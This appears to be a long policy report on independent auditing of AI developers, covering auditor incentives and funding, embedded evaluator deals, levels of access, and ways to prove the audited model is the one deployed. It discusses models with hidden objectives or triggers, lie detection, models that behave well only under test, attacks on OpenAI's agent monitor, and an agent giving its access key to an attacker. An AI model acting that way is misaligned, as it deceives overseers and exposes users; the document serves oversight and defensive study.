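Re-checks work best for claims about performance. A second team could run a random sample of the DoseHelper questions on a saved copy of version 3.2 and compare its error count with the first auditor's. For claims about procedures, the team could check the auditor's description against the test records of a few releases. Judgments about a model's goals are harder to re-check, because two honest experts can read the same transcripts differently. Paying an auditor for agreeing with the second team would then reward guessing what that team will think.

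There are also far fewer AI audits to sample. If a supervisor re-checks one audit in five, an auditor who fabricates ten reports has an 89% chance of facing at least one re-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the auditor has only three clients and fabricates a report for each, the chance is 49%. A supervisor of AI auditors should probably re-check part of every audit.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant based on a report, and the dirtiest plants responded to that threat. A truthful report on an AI developer will change the developer's conduct only if customers, insurers or regulators act on it.

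### Who appoints and who pays

Under the Gujarat reform, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. The main designs for AI assign these powers differently.

| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Developer | Developer | Quick to arrange; money is available | The auditor can lose the client by reporting bad news |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | All developers, through a levy | No single developer controls the fee | Developers may capture the managers |
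| Philanthropy | Auditor and developer, by agreement | Donors | A bad report costs the auditor no fee | The developer can still refuse access |
| State auditor | Government | Taxpayers | Law can compel access | Scarce expertise; political pressure |
| Insurer | Insurer | Insurer, through premiums | The insurer loses money if the audit is wrong | It cares only about losses it covers |
| Licensed verification bodies | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Auditors compete to improve their methods | They may compete to be lenient |
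| Supervisor of auditors | Leaves this to the other designs | A levy or the state | Somebody checks the checkers | Developers may still choose and pay |

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade this kind of independence from 0 to 3. Self-review scores 0, review by a second team under the same management scores 1, and review by a separate organization that the developer pays scores 2. They place most outside audits of algorithms today at 2. An auditor scores 3 only if someone other than the developer appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. A grant-funded nonprofit therefore scores below 3 if the developer can deny it access.

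The Gujarat experiment supports the pooled fund, but it did not test whether plants would keep paying into a fund whose audits reflected badly on them, because the researchers raised the money themselves. A levy on AI developers would have to be compulsory, or at least hard to leave.

A government can demand access that a nonprofit has to request, but official status alone does not make an auditor independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute helped design tasks, but there is no published record of it running a model. A state auditor without its own computing power and staff would depend on others' resources. Brundage and colleagues would rather have a range of private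 auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, than rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, since they pay when a risk turns out worse than the audit suggested. Miles Brundage told Fortune that insurers could make audits a condition of covering AI developers, or companies that depend on AI. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, also lists business customers and investors as possible sources of demand. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $200 million accident from a national disaster. Insurers may also exclude AI from coverage altogether, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on requests for such exclusions.

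The last row of the table is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that the US Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates failures and imposes fines. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. But the American reform mostly did not address the payment problem. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, and that the idea failed. A supervisor can lower *c* by re-checking audits, but it is working against the auditor's financial incentive as long as the company under audit pays the auditor.

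### The credit-rating objection

The most contested design is the licensed verification body. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described one version in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom has pushed legislation for another. Broadly, the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses private bodies to check whether developers meet them. A developer that opts in must get a certificate from one of these bodies and gains partial protection from lawsuits in return.

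Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, calls the idea "catastrophically flawed" and compares it to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one. The government had certified the agencies, but a strict agency lost customers at once, while the penalties for lenient ones came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to meet the legal minimum and compete on speed and price. He doubts customers would prevent this, because much of the harm from an AI failure could fall on other people.

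Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has argued that verifiers working to government standards could keep factual questions separate from political ones. Verifiers also have a reason not to be lenient, since they can lose their licenses if their clients miss the required outcomes. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers can also impose meaningful penalties on developers, so they can act against a client without dropping it and losing its fees. Scholl points out that verifiers in Fathom's version lack this power.

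The evidence from Gujarat strongly supports Scholl on licensing. Auditors there could also lose their certification for false reports, but they filed them anyway. The threat of losing a license only works if somebody detects bad audits soon and often. A re-check could detect a bad audit of a claim like DoseHelper's within days. But if the claim is that a model will not help to cause a catastrophe, the outcome that would test it may come years later or only once, and it would do little good for the government to revoke the auditor's license afterwards.

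Scholl is less convincing about random assignment. He acknowledges that reformers discussed it for credit ratings, but argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. Gujarat's auditors could not compete for clients, yet they could still earn more by being accurate. A fund could likewise give more work to auditors whose findings hold up when re-checked, or pay separately for new methods. The fund would first have to identify accurate auditors, so the dispute again depends on whether anyone can check the claim in time.

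### Two ways of paying in 2026

METR and the consulting firm Accenture both gained unusual access to Anthropic in 2026, on very different financial terms. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It lists foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Donations can be large for a nonprofit. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one group of philanthropists.

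Refusing payment is expensive for an auditor. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of training, so METR has to compete with the developers for staff.

An auditor funded by grants can still have ties to the companies it audits. METR has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it reasons to stay on good terms with them. According to NPR, it also disclosed that it shares a research center with some developers' staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

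Free computing can make an auditor dependent on the company that provides it. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants as resources that an evaluator controls for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. They found that projects that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing they ran on never achieved more than partial independence. METR has much more money than most of those projects, but it too needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. A fund that bought computing time for auditors would therefore remove only part of their dependence.

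Accenture's independence is easier to question. In September Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, with access much like an employee's. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Since December 2025 the two companies have also run a joint business group that promotes the use of Anthropic's products in large companies.

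An unfavorable finding could therefore lose Accenture its audit fee and might also harm a partnership whose value depends on customers trusting Claude. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it. A group of evaluators had meanwhile argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

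No public evidence shows that Accenture has softened a finding, and a firm of its size may survive losing a client more easily than a small auditor could. But readers have to estimate *c* from what they can see, which here includes a fee and a sales partnership. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding embedded evaluators are unsettled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Until it settles the question, it could at least publish how much other business it does with Accenture and have a second auditor that has no such business with it re-check a sample of the work.

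For commercial auditors generally, Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These are sensible minimum terms, but they would not have prevented the false reports in Gujarat, where auditors already worked under strict rules and still had an incentive to please the plants that paid them.

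### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also needs employees willing to explain what the records mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR while it investigated the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. In posts that appear in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote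 that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers wrote in their open letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI gives a different account. It first said that an investigation had confirmed breaches of its rules on confidential information and found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). After the researchers published their letter, OpenAI's research leaders replied that there had been "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns (printed in full in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). They gave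 no details, because OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private. They also committed the company to embedding outside assessors and said that contracts with them were nearly ready.

The public cannot tell which account is true, because neither side has shown what information changed hands. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and it may have legal reasons for staying silent. But the effect on the next employee an auditor calls could be much the same whichever account is true. An employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired will probably say less, and an auditor who hears less will miss more. This raises *m* in the calculation above even if the auditor is entirely honest.

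The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, calls those rules a key early test. An audit contract could include such rules from the start. It could name the staff who may speak to the auditor and the subjects they may discuss, allow confidential interviews without a manager present, and protect anyone who stays within those terms. If the developer removes one of these people during an audit, it should have to tell the auditor and give its reasons to a board committee that can examine the evidence in private.

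### Competence and accreditation

An honest auditor is little use without the skill to find faults. Freedman told NPR that the AI evaluation field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with a past connection might leave nobody able to do the work, so disclosure and waiting periods are more realistic.

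The expertise is also expensive. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that Brundage founded to develop auditing standards, sought $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year including overheads. The institute does not perform audits. Brundage suggests assembling teams from audit firms, security testers, safety nonprofits and universities. For DoseHelper, such a team would need both a clinical pharmacist and a language model expert, because neither could recognize all the errors alone.

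*Accreditation* means that a recognized body has checked whether an auditor is fit to do a particular kind of work. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and processes for managing AI. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements, including on impartiality, for the organizations that certify companies against the first. A buyer can reasonably ask a certifier for accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006, but a certifier who is skilled at judging whether a company follows its risk process may not know how to bring out a model's hidden abilities. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a separate accreditation program for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties. Until one exists, a buyer should ask who will do the work, what experience they have, and what serious faults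 they have found before.

An auditor might also use one language model to read another's logs, but models from the same family may miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply a formula from survey statistics. If the misses of any two reviewers have correlation ρ, then *n* reviewers are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above two. The correlation between real models varies with the task, so the auditor should measure it with planted faults. An auditor that examines Claude with free copies of Claude is technically as well as financially dependent, and should have a person or an unrelated model repeat the most important checks.

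### Legal protection for good-faith auditors

Testing a safeguard often means trying to break it, which a developer's terms of service may forbid. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk legal threats or losing access, and that this has led to calls for a *safe harbor*, a promise that people who follow stated conditions will not face these consequences. An auditor under contract can negotiate permission, but it still needs protection if it goes beyond the narrow test the developer had in mind or if the developer dislikes the result.

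Brundage and colleagues want safe harbors for good-faith auditing and safety research that apply only to auditors who follow established best practices. Under that condition, an auditor who gets past DoseHelper's filters during an agreed test, reports the weakness privately and keeps no patient data should be safe from a lawsuit, but not one who signs the report without running the test.

They also warn against a gap in liability. If a licensed verifier's certificate protected the developer from lawsuits and a safe harbor protected the verifier from negligence claims, a patient who received a wrong dose might have nobody to sue, and neither company would lose much by approving a bad product. Legislators could avoid this by protecting the auditor's testing and honest opinions while leaving it liable to anyone who reasonably relied on a careless report.

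## How much access the auditor needs

An honest and skilled auditor can still approve a false claim if the developer shows it too little. But an auditor could leak anything it sees, so developers have reason to limit access. How much access the auditor needs depends on the claim and on how easily it could pass as true if it were false.

### What each kind of access can settle

With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. The auditor can still test whether DoseHelper gives a wrong dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers by collecting a few thousand answers and counting the errors. But the auditor can't show that DoseHelper has no hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes it recommend a sponsor's drug, because they would find the phrase only by luck.

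*Grey-box access* adds some of the model's internals and records. The auditor might read the raw chain of thought, or see the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass through its layers. With the raw reasoning for every test question, the auditor can determine whether it ever mentioned the sponsor. But suppose the developer has removed the model's knowledge of nerve agents and claims that a week of further training would not bring it back. The auditor cannot check that claim with grey-box access, because checking it requires training the model.

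An auditor with *white-box access* can inspect, run and modify the whole model, for example by training it further to see whether removed behaviors return. But even a full copy of the model won't tell the auditor whether the developer tested it before release, because the weights contain no record of testing.

An auditor checking claims about procedures needs access to records and staff. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An auditor can use test logs and release decisions to determine whether every version of a model passed its tests before customers got it, but not how often the model will fail on questions nobody has asked it yet.

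The investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face shows how little an auditor may be able to do with records alone. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions, but could not query the main model involved. They could study what the agents had done, but could not put that model in the same situation again to see what it would do. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* also reports that the researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

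Experts define these kinds of access differently. Brundage and colleagues' lowest level of audit includes black-box access, raw chains of thought, and the scores a model gives to possible next words. Goyal and colleagues treat those scores as the first step beyond black-box access. A contract should therefore list exactly what the auditor will receive.

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that auditors with access to a model's internals can attack it more effectively, study how it reaches its answers and train it further, while code and documents help them decide where to look. Later experiments had mixed results. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and others in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective,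 while a team that could only query the model did not. They also cite Avi Parrack and colleagues, who found that lie detectors with access to a model's internals were only slightly better than those without it.

### When more data can replace deeper access

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor with shallow access could compensate with more data (more queries to the model) or more compute (measured by the size of the auditor's analysis tool).

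They simulated audits in which they already knew the right answer. For each task they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to find that answer from the information an auditor would have, and scored it on cases it had not seen. They did this 64 times for every combination of access, data and compute. If *P* is the best score a probe can reach with given resources, the auditor can trade access for data wherever

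> P(deep access, little data) = P(shallow access, much data)

On a chart, a line joining all the combinations of resources with the same score shows how much of one resource can substitute for another. The measured scores are lower limits, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough of them has little need to see anything else.

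Another task was to catch a cheating developer. When the auditor queried one of 1,500 small classifiers, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers measured success by the chance that the probe rated a random faked response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however much data and compute it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. More data helped only up to about 100 queries per model.

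The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. More data could nearly make up for a lack of access to the models' layers. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, a probe given 3,000 transcripts but no access to layers scored 0.90 on average. With access to one layer, it scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to further layers added almost nothing, and making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. Results varied by model, and for Mistral's, more data could fully make up for the missing layers.

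But all these lies were of one type, told because the researchers' source data included instructions to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tried the best-equipped probes on other types of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one type, the score was close to chance. More training data often made this worse, probably because the probes were learning details specific to the original lies. An auditor who gets deeper access to catch lies could therefore end up with a detector that works very well on one type of lie but poorly on the types that matter for the audit.

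Classifiers with five inputs are much simpler than frontier models, so these exchange rates between data and access shouldn't be used in contracts, but the pattern is still useful. More data can replace access when the outputs already contain the answer, as they do for DoseHelper's failure rate, but not when a false claim would produce the same outputs as a true one.

### Four levels of assurance

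Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes all the access from the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can exclude | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; chains of thought; written statements by the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps in documents, but no intentional concealment | Achievable; early pilots complete |
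| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; looking for deliberate underperformance; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Carelessness, cherry-picked results and broken policies in the areas examined, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods |
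| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; all relevant staff, decisions and safety communications | Continuous automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, including major secret training runs, but not sabotage of the monitoring itself | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 if large investments began soon |
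| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; facilities at short notice | Hardware checks, including destructive tests of samples; surprise inspections; bounties for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs, but not completely new ways to evade checks | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

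The two lower levels differ most in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, while at AAL-2 it draws its conclusions mainly from evidence it gathers itself. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay for the audit. AAL-4 is meant for cases like an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

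Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Auditors have gained somewhat more access since January. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that began in February, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

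METR's work at Anthropic from August to October matched an AAL-2 audit in its length, access to internal records and use of interviews, although it focused on the single question of how much AI was speeding up research. It was not an AAL-3 audit because Anthropic does not let METR examine everything.

### The agreement between Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to Reuters, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to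 share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

News reports differ on what the team cannot see. The fuller Reuters report lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. An earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and UA.News both say instead that Anthropic may redact much the same categories from METR's reports. The difference matters because an auditor can take redacted material into account, but may not know that a document it has never read contradicts its conclusion.

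Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly dispute these as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Three weeks later, when METR published its estimate of the research speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it used its right to disclose that there were redactions.

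METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Reuters describes them as follows:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.
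- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact material, and they can publicly challenge the redactions.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second.

A company that can approve a first-tier evaluator's reports can also block them, so the absence of a critical report is very weak evidence that the evaluator found nothing to criticize.

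Evaluators did not get these terms easily. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by October 8.

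Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

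The companies feared that evaluators would carry their secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Both would reduce leaks, but both have serious drawbacks. Staff may not speak freely in front of a company observer, and the field has only a few dozen organizations, so barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once would leave few people for each developer.

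### Six people and a very large company

In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside large banks. Krell replies that big banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. He also argues that six people with an employee's access will face as many documents as an employee does and spend most of their time keeping up. He welcomes the access but would treat the findings as those of a pilot.

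The Hugging Face investigation supports him. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators had six days, though, and the team at Anthropic has much longer. Six people may well be enough to answer one well-chosen question in a few months, but they are too few to vouch for a whole company. Their reports should list what they did not have time to examine.

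OpenAI's program involves more organizations but gives them less access. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assignment. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards.

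The assessors' access to OpenAI is considerably limited. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI chooses which employees it may talk to and can withhold information to protect intellectual property, Mother Jones reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the messages employees send each other on OpenAI's internal Slack.

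OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and the investigations but concludes that the program does not keep Altman's promise. An auditor who can speak only to approved staff can still test a model thoroughly, but is much less able to learn about a problem that nobody wrote down.

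### What the developer risks

Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to infer a model's characteristics, extract text from its training data, or train a cheaper model to imitate it. Grey-box access can reveal how a company trains its models, and someone who steals the weights gets the whole product. The auditor may also be easier to steal from than the developer, because it is usually much smaller.

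METR (2026) published its confidentiality measures in February. It sorts information into six levels, from public to strictly siloed. When a company shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation may use the model or see its output. New employees practice deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations. The policy also warns about less obvious leaks, such as calendar titles that reveal too much, bets on public prediction markets, and telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model, which helps them guess which models it does have access to.

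METR requires phishing-resistant logins, limits most services to approved devices, gets ongoing feedback from outside security experts, and conducts security tests and audits at least once a year. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organization's controls on a given date but doesn't show that they work over time.

In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from the spring. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app that controlled them, which an AI had largely written, had a flaw that silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of model credits. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use enormous amounts of computing and the model's developer had donated the credits,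 so there was no bill and no spending limit.

METR had separated sensitive work from ordinary work, so the stolen key worked only for public models and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive.

It worked less well in May, when hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was meant to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but someone had included some sensitive model data by mistake. METR took the service down when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or obtained private data.

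METR has since hired a security lead, put its public services in a separate environment, and added spending alerts where it can. It deserves credit for publishing both incidents, which it calls near misses. The incidents show that a careful auditor can lose control of data through one misplaced file, so a developer can reasonably ask why the auditor needs to hold each item.

An auditor can often check sensitive material without holding a copy of it. It can examine records on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, although this leaves the developer in control of the equipment. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarize what the auditor cannot see directly. Secure enclaves may eventually let an auditor run tests on a model without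 being able to copy it. Summaries need the most caution, because whoever controls the summarizing system can affect what it leaves out.

### Choosing the least access that can prove a claim false

Developers and auditors can settle many arguments about access with one rule:

> Grant the least access at which a false claim would probably fail the audit.

To apply it, the auditor imagines that the claim is false and that the developer doesn't want anyone to find out. It then asks what it would see at the lowest level of access. If it would see the same thing when the claim was true, it needs more access or a different kind.

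The hospital can use its earlier calculation to choose how strict the audit should be. In that calculation, *m* was the chance that a real audit passes a false claim. With the same invented values and an honest auditor, *m* must be no higher than about 0.045 for the hospital to be 98% confident in a claim that passes. If a developer fakes responses, a probe limited to yes-or-no predictions can do no better than guessing. It passes true and false claims equally often, so the hospital's confidence stays at 70%.

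The parties can estimate *m* by planting faults. A second team could prepare altered copies of DoseHelper that favor a sponsor's drug in different ways, and see how many the auditor catches at each level of access. To show with 95% confidence that *m* is below 0.045, the auditor would have to catch 66 out of 66 planted faults. That many trials are easy to run when the test is automated, but 66 is too many for a months-long review of training records, so there the parties must rely on a few planted faults and on judgment.

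Under the rule, the auditor needs black-box access and several thousand questions to check DoseHelper's failure rate. To check that every version passed its tests before release, the auditor needs test logs, release records and private conversations with the staff who ran the tests, but not the weights. To check that the developer did not design the assistant to favor a sponsor, the auditor needs the assistant's hidden instructions and training rewards, and can use its raw reasoning as a further check. Only the claim that further training would not restore a dangerous ability requires white-box access, and the auditor can test that claim on the developer's own machines.

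The contract should also let the auditor ask for more access when it finds something unexpected, such as a gap in the logs or a score that changes when the test questions change. If the developer refuses access that the rule requires, the auditor should report that it could not test the claim, even if the results looked good from outside.

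## Proving that the audited system is the one in use

In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars that passed laboratory emissions tests but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. The engine software detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by driving the cars with measuring instruments on board. The laboratory readings were accurate but did not show how much customers' cars emitted on the road.

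An AI developer could similarly mislead an auditor by answering the auditor's questions with a careful model and everyone else's with a cheaper one. Even an accurate audit would then be worthless to customers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, such as using a smaller model, cutting the time spent on reasoning, or reusing an old answer to a similar question.

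If a developer replaces the audited model with another, an auditor can expose the swap by linking each answer to the model files it tested. This check would not expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because the same files run during the audit and in deployment. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so comparing the two copies would not have exposed the cheating on emissions tests.

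### Committing to one version

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short code, often 64 characters long. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A developer can therefore publish the code and keep the file secret. For DoseHelper 3.2, the procedure would be:

1. The developer collects everything that affects an answer, including the weights, the hidden instructions (or system prompt), the filters and the drug database. It hashes each item together with a random number, then hashes the list of results into a single code.
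2. It publishes this code in a log whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed.
3. The auditor recomputes the code from the files it is about to test, and stops if the two codes differ. Otherwise it runs the tests and names the code in its signed report.
4. Each later answer comes with evidence that the system behind the code produced it, and the hospital compares that code with the one in the report.

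A system prompt may be only a few sentences long, so without the random numbers an outsider could hash likely versions until one matched. Hashing the items separately lets the auditor check which ones have changed. If the developer updates only the drug database, the auditor can confirm that the weights and filters are the same and limit the new tests accordingly.

The list of items has to be complete. Song's version covers the weights exactly as the provider runs them, the number format, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each word. The number format matters because providers often *quantize* a model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, which can change its answers. If DoseHelper sends hard questions to a second model that is not on the list, the published code will still be correct, but the hospital will get those answers from a model that nobody audited.

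A hash also contains no information about quality. It can reveal that a configuration has changed but not whether the change matters, because a harmless correction alters the hash as much as a dangerous one. Most importantly, the first three steps don't secure the fourth, because a developer can print the right code beside an answer from any model. Secure enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and statistical comparison are three ways to verify that the answer came from the audited model.

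### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is protected hardware that runs a program in encrypted memory, which even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign an *attestation*, a statement that includes the hash of the program it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to connect an audit with later use, even when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other:

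1. The enclave starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. Its attestation shows both parties that the key belongs to that program.
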